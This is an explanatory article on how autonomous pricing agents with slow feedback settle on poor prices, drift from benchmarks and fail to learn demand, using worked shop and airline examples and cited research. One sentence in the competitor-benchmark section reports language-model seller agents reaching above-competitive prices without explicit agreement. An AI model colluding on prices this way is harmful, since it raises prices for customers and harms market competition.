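# Autonomous optimisation with slow feedback: how agents settle on poor solutions, drift from benchmarks, and can be overseen

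## What are slow feedback, a local optimum and drift?

In autonomous optimisation, a software agent repeatedly makes a decision, measures the result and revises the decision, with little human work. Pricing is a common example. Airlines, hotels and ride-hailing firms have long used algorithms to change their prices as demand changes, and some online retailers now use language models to do this. *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that adjusts product discounts every day on Tao Factory, an Alibaba shopping platform.

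Such an agent depends on the results of its decisions, and in pricing some of those results come late. The feedback delay is the time between a decision and the results that show whether it was good. If the delay is long and the agent keeps making decisions in the meantime, it can settle on a poor price, or move far from a sensible one, while its current figures look good.

### The loop

A hypothetical shop sells six-month subscriptions to sewing patterns online. An extra subscriber costs the shop nothing to serve, and customers renew at the price they joined at. Every Monday an agent sets the price for new customers, and at the end of the week it counts the sign-ups and revises the price. Each of these rounds is an iteration. The result also depends on how many of that week's customers renew, which the agent learns only six months later, after about 25 more price changes.

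From then on, each week's revenue reflects both old and new decisions. Week 27's revenue consists of first payments at that week's price and renewals from customers who joined in week 1. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (Shen and Jaillet, 2026) similarly splits the value of a hotel's pricing decision into an immediate part, the bookings, and a delayed part, the cancellations and changes that follow 1 to 14 days later and account for 20–40% of revenue. An agent that attributes all of today's revenue to today's price misjudges the delayed part.

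An agent that speeds up computer code gets feedback much sooner. In *AutoKernel* (2026), by Jaber and Jaber, a language-model agent rewrites kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. The agent edits one file, and a fixed set of tests checks that the output is still correct and times the code. The system keeps the edit if the code passes and runs more than 1% faster, and otherwise restores the old version. Each attempt takes about 90 seconds, so a ten-hour night allows 300 to 400 attempts. The pattern shop would need almost six years to try 300 weekly prices, and 150 years if it waited for the renewals each time. The coding agent also has a definite check on each attempt. Ma and colleagues point out that pricing, unlike mathematics, has no such test of correctness.

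Delays in real businesses vary widely. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 15 online platforms, where a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Airbnb's experiments on pricing algorithms usually take four months. Even a much longer wait may not give a clear answer. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports an experiment in which subscription discounts had mostly negative effects on revenue after 18 months. It gives two likely reasons: the discounts went to the wrong subscribers, or 18 months was too soon to judge them.

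An effect can also change while it is being measured. In an experiment on more than 800 vending machines, Xu (2026, *Reference-Dependent Pricing*) raised the base price by 3% or 6% on a random selection of them. Customer numbers fell at first, then recovered over the following months. Anyone who stopped counting after the first few weeks would have overestimated the loss of customers.

### Three different failures

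Slow feedback, a local optimum and drift have different causes, and it takes a different observation to detect each one. People often call any agent with poor prices "stuck" or "off course", which doesn't distinguish between the three.

A local optimum is a choice that no small change improves, though a distant choice is better. Suppose 160 people visit the pattern shop each week: 100 hobbyists who will pay up to $20 and 60 dressmakers who will pay up to $60. At $20 everyone buys and the shop takes $3,200. At $19 it takes $3,040. At $21 the hobbyists leave and it takes $1,260. An agent that moves a dollar at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at $20, even with correct figures, although $60 would bring in $3,600. It gets stuck because revenue has more than one peak and the agent searches in small steps. Testing a price from $54 to $60 would reveal the better peak, but no price from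 $21 to $53 beats $20.

Even with fast feedback, the coding agent can get stuck at a local optimum, because it keeps only changes that make the code faster. But starting again from a different design takes it only minutes.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's choice is the best one given its beliefs, and the data from that choice never contradict those beliefs, even if the beliefs are wrong. For example, the shop might have different customers, whose weekly sign-ups equal 200 minus two for every dollar of the price. The best price is then $50, which brings 100 sign-ups and $5,000 a week. But the agent has estimated that sign-ups equal 320 minus eight for every dollar. On that estimate, the best price is $20, with 160 sign-ups. So the agent charges $20 and, apart from chance variation, gets the 160 sign-ups it expected each week.

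This price is not a local optimum, because the shop would bring in more at $21. It would get 158 sign-ups and $3,318 at that price, but the agent estimates 152 sign-ups and $3,192, so it has no reason to try. The agent misses this improvement because its own choices limit what it can observe. Deliberately varying the price would reveal the error, and even a small variation would be enough if it lasted long enough for its effect to stand out from the noise.

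The term "self-confirming equilibrium" comes from game theory. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it for players whose beliefs about their opponents are correct for everything that happens in play but may be wrong about the rest. For a seller facing a market, economists use a related notion, the Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent acts optimally given the belief that best fits the data its own action generates.

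Unlike the shop at $20, an agent that overlooks contrary evidence already has that evidence and could find its error by reading the record more closely. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems built from several language-model agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages may not carry over, because the tasks had little to do with pricing and a language model did the annotation.

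Drift is cumulative movement away from a stated benchmark over many iterations. Suppose the shop still has the second public, and the agent has the correct estimate of sign-ups and raises the price by 2% a week from $20. With each rise, the shop loses about one sign-up but collects more in first payments that week. After 26 weeks the price is $33.47, 67% higher, and no customer who joined at the agent's prices has yet come up for renewal. If customers who pay more than $25 seldom renew, the first sign of trouble arrives in week 38, when the price is $42, although the agent passed $25 in week 12.

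Drift comes from many steps that each look acceptable but that nobody adds up. Comparing the current price with a fixed starting point would reveal it. Systems that decide in increments are obvious candidates for drift. The model at Tao Factory, for example, chooses how much to change yesterday's discount rather than setting the discount directly, because different kinds of product have different usual discounts. Business rules restrict the changes it may make. A cap on the daily change would not prevent drift by itself, because thirty moves of one percentage point can still add up to thirty points in a month.

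Slow feedback, local optima and drift can occur together or in sequence. An agent may drift for months and then settle on a local optimum, or it may hold a wrong belief that its data confirm while the market moves further from that belief.

### Learning, and what it costs

To correct a wrong belief, the agent needs exploration, which means trying a choice to learn from it, even if the agent expects a worse result now. For the shop at $20, the agent estimates that trying $21 would cost only $8 a week. A myopic policy would still stay at $20, because it takes the choice that looks best now and gives no weight to what the agent could learn from another.

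A myopic agent can still learn. *Dynamic Wholesale Pricing under Censored-Demand Learning* (2026) compares myopic and forward-looking firms in simulation. Both update their beliefs as sales come in, but only the forward-looking firms consider how today's decision will affect what they learn.

Regret is the total shortfall against the best choice in hindsight. By charging $20 instead of $50, the shop forgoes $1,800 in first payments every week, or $46,800 over half a year, and this loss doesn't appear in its accounts. Exploration usually adds to regret in the short run, in the hope that better prices later will more than make up for it.

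Because the result that matters arrives slowly, firms commonly rely on a proxy, an early measurement used in its place. The shop uses the week's sign-ups as a proxy for what its subscribers will eventually pay. Proxies often work. Participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run, but they named some pricing experiments among the exceptions.

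A firm also cannot correct a pricing proxy by a fixed amount, because the error can run in opposite directions for different customers. In three field studies of price promotions, *Long-Run Effects of Promotion Depth on New Versus Established Customers* found that deep discounts made first-time customers buy more in future and established customers buy less. A firm that relied on the short-run response would therefore charge new customers too much and established customers too little.

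### Far from which benchmark?

A benchmark is an outside reference for judging the agent's decisions. Calling a price "far from the benchmark" is meaningless unless the benchmark is named, as the shop's price after 26 weeks shows. The rival's price and the expert's figure below are invented, like the rest of the shop example.

| Benchmark | Its price | Where $33.47 stands |
|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | $20 | 67% above |
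| A human expert's estimate | $25 | 34% above |
| A competitor's price | $35 | 4% below |
| Best price in hindsight, first payments only | $50 | 33% below |

The same agent has strayed badly, or hardly moved from the market, or not gone far enough. All four benchmarks have weaknesses.

Theorists favour the hindsight optimum and measure regret from it. Nobody knows it outside a simulation, because it depends on sales at prices the shop never charged. The $50 in the table would also change once renewals came in. Another difficulty arises when today's price affects who comes back tomorrow. If the shop had charged $50 from the start, it would have different subscribers by now. *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* (2026) studies such a market and distinguishes the loss on each decision, given the learner's actual situation, from the difference in total revenue between two policies that have each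 followed their own path.

The previous policy is easy to look up, but it may have been poor, and the market may have changed since. *Context-Based Dynamic Pricing with Online Clustering* (2019) reports a month-long field test at Alibaba in which revenue per customer rose by 10.14% on the previous month for products priced by the new algorithm. Revenue per customer also rose by 4.39% in the control group, which kept the old policy. Comparing with the previous month therefore overstates the algorithm's gain, which was less than six percentage points against the old policy over the same days.

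The firm can make the fairer comparison by keeping part of the market on the old policy, as a holdout. However, Sigerson and colleagues note that a long experiment on a changing treatment measures the effect of the whole sequence of changes. If the agent never stops revising its prices, after a year the shop would know their combined effect, but not whether the current price is any good.

Competitors' prices are current and often public, but closeness to them is weak evidence that the shop's price is right. A competitor may have different costs and customers, and it may be basing its own prices on the shop's. If two sellers follow each other upwards, each stays close to its benchmark while both prices rise. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied simulated markets with two language-model sellers and notes that earlier work had already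 found such agents reaching prices above the competitive level without explicit agreement.

The remaining option is the expert, who can take account of things missing from the sales data, such as a rival about to close. But experts learned from prices that they or their colleagues chose. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that learners who start with identical goals and beliefs can end up overconfident or underconfident, depending only on the outcomes they happened to observe. The learners in the model are idealised, but a manager who has never charged more than $25 has no better evidence about $50 than the agent has.

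### No bad intent required

All three failures can happen even when the agent has the right goal, though sometimes the goal is flawed too. The agent at the local optimum was pursuing exactly the revenue its owner wanted. An agent told to count renewals as well as sign-ups would still have only sign-ups to go on for its first six months, and could drift during that time.

Wrong beliefs can persist under even more favourable conditions. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), considers a seller that has a model of demand with the right form, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and values future profit, including the profit from what it learns now. The seller may experiment and still never learn how demand truly responds to its prices, because at some point another experiment is worth too little to it. Kaji and his co-authors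 proved this for a stable market in which nobody reacts strategically, and they note that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change the conclusion.

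## How can an agent's own data confirm a wrong price?

The pattern shop stuck at $20 held a wrong belief that its own sales confirmed. In most markets, many wrong beliefs can be confirmed this way, each with its own price. In a simple market, a few lines of algebra are enough to find them all.

### A seller that is never surprised

Suppose a seller has no costs and its weekly sales are 100 − 10p, where p is the price in dollars. Revenue is then p(100 − 10p), which peaks at a price of $5, with 50 sales and $250 a week. The seller leaves pricing to an agent whose model predicts sales of 40 − 2.5p. Under that model, the best price is $8. The agent charges $8, predicts 40 − 20 = 20 sales and observes 100 − 80 = 20, so its forecast is exactly right. But revenue is only $160 a week, $90 less than at $5.

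Like the pattern shop's agent, this agent expects to lose money from a small price change that would in fact make money. At a price of $7, it would expect to earn $157.50 but would actually earn $210.

To find every belief of this kind, suppose the agent believes that sales are a − bp. Its price must be the best one given that belief, which means p = a/(2b), or a = 2bp. Its prediction must also match the sales at that price, so a − bp = 100 − 10p. Putting the first equation into the second gives bp = 100 − 10p, and therefore

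p = 100/(b + 10), with a = 200b/(b + 10).

Every positive value of b gives a belief that the seller's sales will confirm. Only b = 10 is correct.

| Believed sales | Price charged | Sales, predicted and observed | Weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2 − p | $9.09 | 9.1 | $83 |
| 40 − 2.5p | $8.00 | 20 | $160 |
| 66.7 − 5p | $6.67 | 33.3 | $222 |
| 100 − 10p (true) | $5.00 | 50 | $250 |
| 120 − 15p | $4.00 | 60 | $240 |
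| 160 − 40p | $2.00 | 80 | $160 |

An agent charges too much if it underestimates how strongly customers respond to price, and too little if it overestimates this. The share of revenue lost is ((10 − b)/(10 + b))², so it depends only on the ratio of the believed slope to the true one. An agent that believes the slope is a quarter of its true value, or four times it, loses 36% of revenue. The loss is 11% if the slope is wrong by a factor of two, and under 0.3% if it is wrong by a tenth.

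The error lasts because sales at a single price contain no information about the slope. After a year at $8, the agent has a very accurate estimate of sales at that price, about 20 units. But every line with a − 8b = 20 passes through that point, including both the true line and the agent's. The variance of an estimated slope is the variance of the noise divided by the sum of the squared distances of the prices from their average. If the price never changes, that sum stays at zero however many weeks of data the agent collects.

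Very small price changes hardly help the agent estimate the slope of demand. Suppose weekly sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5. To tell a slope of 10 from a slope of 2.5 with a margin of two standard errors, the agent would need about four weeks at $8 and four at $7. Comparing $8 with $7.92 would take more than 500 weeks at each price.

### Two prices, then two demand curves

Even an agent that plans ahead and values information may not escape a wrong price. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, compared a seller choosing from a finite list of prices to a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise his finding that even a seller that follows the optimal policy cannot be certain of eventually learning its demand.

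A two-price version of the stuck seller shows why. Suppose the agent may charge only $8 or $5. Its long sales record shows that $8 brings in $160 a week. It assigns a 98% chance to selling 27.5 units a week at $5, for $137.50, and a 2% chance to selling 50, for $250. One week at $5 would show which figure is right, at an expected cost of $20.25. In return, the agent would get a 2% chance of earning an extra $90 in every later week, worth an expected $1.80 a week.

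Whether the test is worth running depends on the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a dollar next week compared with a dollar now. With a factor of 0.9, all the later weeks together count as much as nine weeks at full weight, so the test is worth $16.20 and by its own estimate the agent does better to stay at $8. With a factor of 0.95, they count as much as nineteen, so the test is worth $34.20 and the agent should run it. However, for any factor below one, the agent will ignore a small enough chance that $5 is better. At 0.99, the cutoff is about one in 400. If the agent stays at $8, its estimate of that chance never changes, because sales at $8 give no information about sales at $5.

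Incomplete learning, where estimates stop improving before they reach the truth, can happen even when the seller isn't limited to a short list of prices. In *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, McLennan (1984) let the seller charge any price in a range, with the seller knowing that one of two straight demand curves was the true one. He showed that for some pairs of curves, a seller following the optimal policy may never find out which.

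Harrison and his co-authors studied a similar market with a myopic seller. Customers arrive one at a time and either buy or don't. On the steep curve, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p and the best price is 0.78. On the flat curve, the chance is 0.8 − 0.3p and the best price is 1.33. The two curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale.

Now suppose the seller comes to believe the flat curve has a two-thirds chance of being true. Averaging the curves with those weights gives 1 − 0.5p, for which the best price is 1. The seller charges 1, and because whatever the customer does fits both curves equally well, the belief stays at two-thirds and the seller keeps charging 1.

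Harrison and colleagues proved that when both curves are straight, the seller's belief can approach this trap but never jump over it. A seller that starts at even odds can therefore never become more than two-thirds sure of the flat curve. It always ends up in the trap if the flat curve is true, and half the time if the steep curve is true, so three sellers in four get stuck overall. The half can be calculated because a Bayesian belief, averaged over all possible histories, stays at its starting value. The seller's final belief in the flat curve must therefore average 0.5. That belief is two-thirds in every history where the flat curve is true. Where the steep curve is true, it is two-thirds in some share s of histories and zero in the rest. So 0.5 = 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × s × 2/3, which gives s = 0.5.

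Each customer then brings in 0.50 instead of 0.53 or 0.54, a loss of 6% or 8%. This loss is modest, but it continues indefinitely. In 10,000 simulated histories, the average cumulative loss equalled the ideal profit from 14.5 customers after 250 arrivals and from 27.4 customers after 500.

Not every myopic seller gets stuck. In a second example, with S-shaped demand curves, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief shifts. The curves cross at 0.95, a price the seller never charges, so every sale provides some information. The total loss levelled off at about four customers' worth of profit. Whether a myopic agent gets stuck therefore also depends on the shape of demand.

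### One unlucky result

A learner can get stuck even without a demand curve. Suppose a shop has two offers. Offer A persuades 60% of customers to buy and offer B persuades 40%. The shop shows each offer to one customer, and from then on a greedy learner always uses the offer with the higher success rate so far. There is a 16% chance (40% × 40%) that the first customer turns down A and the second accepts B. A's success rate is then zero, while B's may fall later but can never reach zero after one sale, so the learner never tries A again.

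Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, recall this classic case and the proofs that extend it. The failure still has a substantial probability when the learner begins with many trials of each option, or when it is somewhat optimistic about options it has rarely tried.

Banihashem and colleagues also studied a more hopeful arrangement, in which decision-makers take turns, each making a few choices in a row and seeing everything their predecessors saw. Someone with ten choices to make has a reason to use the first one or two as experiments. They proved that with two options, yes-or-no results and a small cost for each try, there is still always some chance that the better option is tried only a few times and then never again. Expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time, whatever the fixed length of a turn. A firm that hands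 pricing to a series of short-lived agents, each with the full sales record, is in a similar position, so letting each agent experiment for its own benefit would not be enough to guarantee that they find the better price.

Greedy learners can come close to the best possible performance when customers differ so much that the best choice keeps changing, because the learner then tries different options without deliberate exploration. They can also do well when a very large number of options are almost as good as the best. Variety among customers may therefore help an agent learn if it sets personal discounts, but not if it sets a single price for everybody. A later section covers experiments on whether language models choose greedily in practice.

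### Learning a whole demand curve

An agent in a real market rarely knows that demand follows one of two curves, so it has to estimate both the level of demand and its slope. Kaji and colleagues connect this problem to work by Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), who studied optimal experimentation with an unknown linear process. The two papers by Kaji and colleagues, from December 2026, give the most general results on the problem so far.

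In their model, an agent chooses an action x in each period and observes an outcome

y = α + βx + ε.

For a seller, x is the price and y is a measure of demand. The level α and the slope β are fixed but unknown, and ε is normally distributed noise, drawn anew each period. The agent knows the relationship has this form. It starts with normally distributed beliefs about α and β, which rule out no values, and updates them by Bayes' rule. It makes no statistical errors, so if it ends up wrong, the cause must be the prices it chose.

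A belief that level and slope are a and b, together with an action x, forms a Berk–Nash equilibrium when it meets two conditions:

- The action x is the best one if a and b are correct.
- The belief predicts the right average outcome at that action, so that a + bx = α + βx.

These two conditions produced the stuck seller's beliefs, and each row of the table above is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The first paper derives the same kind of curve for its own pricing example. The true belief lies on the curve along with all the wrong ones.

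A learner will not necessarily end up in a wrong equilibrium just because one exists. Real sales are noisy, so after a good week the agent slightly raises its estimate of demand and slightly changes its price. Two different prices are in principle enough to identify a straight-line demand curve, so these changes seem to act as unplanned experiments, and the agent may correct its estimate given enough time.

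Kaji and colleagues proved in Part I that time is not enough. The agent's precision about the slope grows each period by roughly the square of the gap between its new price and the average of its past prices. When the action depends only on the estimated slope, the next gap is approximately

next gap ≈ gap × (1 + c × noise / V),

where V is the precision so far and c measures how strongly the action responds to the estimated slope. The multiplier averages one, but repeated multiplication by a random number that averages one tends to shrink things: a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. A small gap produces little information, so the estimate barely changes, and neither does the price.

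The price can therefore keep moving forever while the total evidence stays finite. If the gap started at 1 and halved every period, its squares would be 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which never add up to more than 4/3. In the actual model, the shrinkage is random and weakens as evidence accumulates. Most of the difficulty in the proof is showing that the total still stays finite.

The theorem applies to any decision rule that meets two requirements. The action must change smoothly with the agent's beliefs when those beliefs are nearly certain. It must also respond to changes in the estimated slope that data at the current action could not detect. In almost every possible market, an agent with such a rule settles on a wrong estimate of the slope with probability one. Myopic profit maximisation meets both requirements, as do rules of thumb such as spending a base amount on advertising plus a multiple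 of its estimated return. An agent held at a price cap learns nothing about the slope simply because it charges only one price.

A rule that aims for a fixed outcome, such as filling exactly 50 rooms, is an exception because it fails the second requirement. Under such a rule, two beliefs that predict the same sales at the current price also recommend the same price. In a worked case of this kind, an agent that starts out fairly confident and close to the truth learns it fully with probability close to one. Its adjustments also shrink, but slowly enough that the evidence keeps growing. A hotel that prices to fill a set number of rooms may therefore learn more about demand than one that prices for profit.

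Kaji and his co-authors also simulated 2,000 identical advertisers who all started from a belief centred on the true values. After 5,000 periods, chance alone had led 56% of them to overestimate their baseline sales and underestimate the effect of advertising, while the other 44% made the opposite mistake.

The theorem guarantees an error but doesn't determine its size, and a slope that is wrong by a tenth costs the stuck seller almost nothing. The paper's other main result explains the expensive cases. If an agent starts with a sufficiently confident belief close to a bad equilibrium, it stays nearby with probability as close to one as desired, even if its beliefs still allow for every alternative. An agent that starts with a confident estimate based on years of sales at about $8 is therefore at greater risk than one that starts out unsure.

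### Patient agents stop too

The forward-looking seller of Part II, which values what it learns, can also stop learning before it knows the true demand. Kaji and colleagues proved this for every discount factor below one. As the seller becomes more confident, small deviations from its preferred price provide less useful information, until the optimal policy is so close to a smooth rule that the argument of Part I applies again. Therefore, except in some knife-edge markets, no policy with a positive chance of learning demand completely is optimal for a seller with a discount factor below one.

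The pricing simulation in Part II gives some idea of the size of the error. The true slope is −1. Sellers who began with confident estimates near −1.5 finished with a median of −1.57 after 1,000 periods, and those who began near −0.5 finished with a median of −0.66. If these sellers ended at the matching equilibrium prices, the formula used for the stuck seller gives losses of about 5% and 4% of revenue, respectively. However, the simulation used a discount factor of 0.6. If each period were a week, a dollar four weeks away would count for only 13 cents, which is very impatient for a business. The theorem also holds for patient sellers, but these figures don't show how far a patient seller's final estimate would be from the true slope.

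A seller can learn completely and still achieve the best possible performance only in the limit of infinite patience, where it cares only about long-run average profit. Many guarantees for learning algorithms use this standard. They show that average regret will shrink to zero, without accounting for how early the costs of learning arrive. An algorithm can satisfy such a guarantee and still be a poor choice for a firm that needs its profits this year.

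Both papers assume a straight demand curve and a stable market without competitors, outside data or compulsory experiments. The theorems therefore describe what happens when an agent learns only from its own data, and they do not estimate how often real pricing agents get stuck at a wrong price.

An agent left alone in this way can cost its owner money even when stopping its tests is the right choice under its own objective. In the two-price example, the agent with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 declined a $20 test because it valued the result at $16. An owner with a weekly factor of 0.998, which corresponds to discounting the future by about 10% a year, would value the same result at almost $900. Kaji and his co-authors point out that in an automated system a short horizon is a design choice, because the system maximises whatever per-period objective its developers wrote. The owner would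 not discover the problem by checking the agent's forecasts, because at $8 they are accurate every week.

### When the model leaves something out

So far, the agent's model has had the right form, and only its parameter values have been uncertain. If the model leaves out something important about customers, each update can make the agent's decisions worse.

The best-known case comes from airlines. An airline that sells the same seats at a high and a low fare stops selling cheap tickets when a certain number of seats remain, called the protection level, and keeps those seats for customers who will pay more. Airlines have long set this level with Littlewood's rule, a 1972 formula that keeps a seat for the high fare as long as the chance of selling it at that fare is greater than the low fare divided by the high fare. With fares of $200 and $140, the chance must be above 70%. The rule assumes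 that demand for expensive tickets doesn't depend on whether cheap ones are available.

Some people who would pay the high fare buy the cheap ticket when they can. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) showed that an airline that ignores this can enter a downward spiral in which protection levels, high-fare sales and revenue all fall.

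Suppose a plane has 100 seats and the same 90 people want to fly each time. The 70 flexible travellers book first, and they will pay $200 but prefer to pay $140. The 20 business travellers book later and buy only the $200 ticket. Before the airline had a low fare, it sold 90 tickets at $200 and earned $18,000. It now introduces the $140 fare and forecasts high-fare demand of 90. If that forecast is certain, Littlewood's rule protects 90 seats for the high fare. After each flight, the airline uses the number of high-fare tickets sold as its next forecast.

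| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $140 | Sold at $200 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 80 | $17,400 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 70 | $16,800 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 60 | $16,200 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $15,600 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 40 | $15,000 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $14,400 |
| 7 | 30 | 70 | 20 | $13,800 |
| 8 | 20 | 70 | 20 | $13,800 |

On the first flight, ten flexible travellers take the ten cheap seats, so the airline sells 80 high-fare tickets instead of the 90 it forecast. It concludes that demand has weakened and offers ten more cheap seats on the next flight, which ten more travellers take. The pattern repeats, and by the seventh flight the airline has lost 23% of its original revenue, although it carries the same 90 people, all of whom would still pay $200. On the eighth flight it forecasts 20 high-fare sales and makes 20, so the spiral ends at a price mix that the data confirm,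 just as the stuck seller's sales confirmed its $8 price.

Using more data slows the fall but doesn't prevent it. If the airline averages high-fare sales over all past flights, the protection level falls to 30 after 227 flights instead of after six.

An earlier conference version of the work, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), adds random demand and customers who will pay only the low fare. The plane again has 100 seats, the low fare is 70% of the high one, and about 50 customers of each kind want to fly. The best protection level is 95. If the airline applied its wrong model once, without learning, it would protect 70 seats and earn about as much as 91 high fares. In the simulation it learned from its sales instead, and over 2,000 flights the protection level fell from 100 to the worst possible value. The plane then fills up at the low fare and earns only as much as 70 high fares,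 so the airline would have done better to keep its first wrong answer and ignore the data. The fall is hard to reverse because the business travellers book last, so the airline almost never sells more high-fare tickets than it has protected seats. Littlewood's rule then sets the next protection level towards the lower end of those sales.

The stuck seller needed to change its price, but varying its decisions would not have helped this airline. The protection level in the table already changes on almost every flight, and in the airline's records, each time it released ten more cheap seats to flexible travellers, it sold ten fewer expensive ones. Its model had no term for that relationship, so it treated every fall in expensive sales as evidence of weaker demand.

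In *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Eijken (2009) simulated a standard airline method with the missing term added, so that it allowed for customers who switch between fares. This reduced the spiral but didn't eliminate it. He also warns against treating the end of the spiral as the goal, since a method can prevent it and still earn little. An airline that never sold a cheap ticket would avoid the spiral, but it would fly with empty seats on routes where many people will pay only the low fare.

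## How does delay turn small errors into large ones?

The stuck seller and the airline saw the result of each decision before making the next. An agent with slow feedback makes many decisions before it sees the result of the first. If that first decision contains a small error, the agent can repeat it or build on it for months before the error shows up in any figure.

### How far a price moves before the first result

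Suppose an agent raises its price by 2% every week, and customers who find a price too high leave 12 weeks after it takes effect. When the first evidence arrives, the agent has made 12 rises and its price is 1.02^12 ≈ 1.27 times the starting price, or 27% higher. In general, after d changes in the same direction, each by a share s, the price is

(1 + s)^d

times its starting level. To stay within a limit L until the first result arrives, the agent can change its price by at most (1 + L)^(1/d) − 1 each time. With a limit of 10% and 12 changes, that is about 0.8% a week.

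| Changes before the first result | Distance from the start at 2% a change | Largest change that stays within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 2.4% |
| 12 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 26 | 67% | 0.37% |
| 52 | 180% | 0.18% |

In the formula, d is the number of changes, not the number of weeks. An agent that changes its price daily makes 84 changes in 12 weeks, and even if each one raises the price by only 0.3%, they compound to a 29% rise.

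As at the pattern shop, the first result reflects the oldest price. If customers start to leave once the price is more than 10% above the starting price, the agent passes this point in week 5 but sees the first departures in week 17, when its price is 40% above the start. Smaller changes reduce the overshoot, but they also slow down good moves. The pattern shop, which should have charged $50, would need 47 weeks to get there from $20 at 2% a week, and 115 weeks at 0.8%.

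All these figures assume that every change goes in the same direction. If the agent moved up or down by 2% at random, it would typically be only about 7% from its starting price after 12 weeks. Small errors add up fastest when they all go in one direction, which a misleading early measurement can cause.

### What delay costs an agent that waits

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much regret a delay adds, which depends on the type of market. In a stable random market, results at each price vary by chance around a fixed average. In what theorists call an adversarial market, results can change in any way from one round to the next, whether or not anyone means harm.

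In the stable market, delay adds a bounded amount to expected regret. For each option, that amount is at most the option's shortfall against the best option, multiplied by the largest number of its results that are outstanding at any one time. Suppose the two-price seller, which makes $160 a week at $8 and $250 at $5, gets its results after 12 weeks. The delay costs it at most 12 × $90 = $1,080, whether it trades for one year or ten. That is minor over ten years, but over one year it is 23% of what the seller would lose by charging $8 throughout.

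The algorithm behind this bound keeps a separate queue of results for each price. An ordinary learning algorithm, designed for immediate feedback, runs inside it and requests a result at a particular price. If the queue for that price contains a result, the inner algorithm uses it and continues. Otherwise, the seller keeps charging that price until a result for it arrives. The inner algorithm therefore learns as if there were no delay. This works because each result is labelled with the date of the decision that produced it, and because in a stable market an old result at $5 is as informative as a new one.

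In an adversarial market, old results may no longer apply. For a constant delay of 12 weeks, Joulani and his co-authors' method runs 13 copies of the learning algorithm in rotation. Each copy decides once every 13 weeks and has its previous result by then, but it learns from only a thirteenth of the data. If the guaranteed limit on regret grows with the square root of time when there is no delay, the 12-week delay multiplies that limit by √13, or about 3.6.

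Later work reduced that multiplier. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives the best rate for adversarial problems as √(KT) + √D, ignoring constants and logarithms, where K is the number of options, T the number of rounds and D the sum of all the delays. With 50 possible prices and a 12-week delay, this is about 1.5 times the rate without delay, instead of 3.6 times. With only two prices, it is still 3.4 times. The delay is now a separate term, but in an adversarial market that term grows for as long as the agent runs.

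Schlisselberg and colleagues also tightened the result for stable markets. In their bound, the loss from delay is roughly the average shortfall of the options times the number of missing results. For the two-price seller that is about $540, the same as it would lose by alternating between $8 and $5 for the first 12 weeks. A single algorithm achieves both rates without being told which kind of market it is in. It starts by assuming the market is stable, occasionally retests options it has ruled out, and switches to a more cautious method if the results contradict that assumption.

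These guarantees assume that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's customers, and they measure regret against the best single option. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) extends the guarantees to problems where each decision changes the next situation. In the paper's regret bound, delay again adds a term that grows with the square root of the total delay, but this term is also multiplied by the cube of the number of decisions in an episode. The problem also restarts with each episode, whereas a shop with existing customers cannot start afresh.

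Like the pricing arithmetic, two other papers link the harm from delay to how much the learner moves. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits regret into the part a learner would have without delay and a "prediction-drift" part. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) shows that learning with late results is, apart from a smaller term, no harder than learning with prompt results and a penalty for every move. The penalty rises in proportion to the number of results still missing, which is a reason to take smaller steps when many are outstanding. Both papers assume convex losses, which have no separate local optima, so their guarantees do not cover the shop stuck at the lower of two revenue peaks.

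Delay alone does not trap an agent in a poor solution if the agent waits for results before drawing conclusions, credits those results to the right decisions and keeps exploring. It can continue trading while it waits.

### Stale and partial results

The simplest mistake with a late result is to attribute it to the latest decision. Suppose the agent that raised its price past its customers' limit in week 5 sees the departures in week 17 and cuts its price from week 18. The prices in weeks 6 to 17 were also too high, each higher than the last, so departures keep rising until week 29. If the agent matches each week's departures with that week's price, it could conclude that the cut is driving customers away.

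The same problem occurs in mobile networks. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (2026) describes controllers whose effect on speed and response time appears after a random delay. If the learning algorithm ignores the delay, it stores actions with the wrong results, which destabilises its learning. For agents running simulated businesses, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that useful experience links a decision to the state in which the agent made it and to its later consequences.

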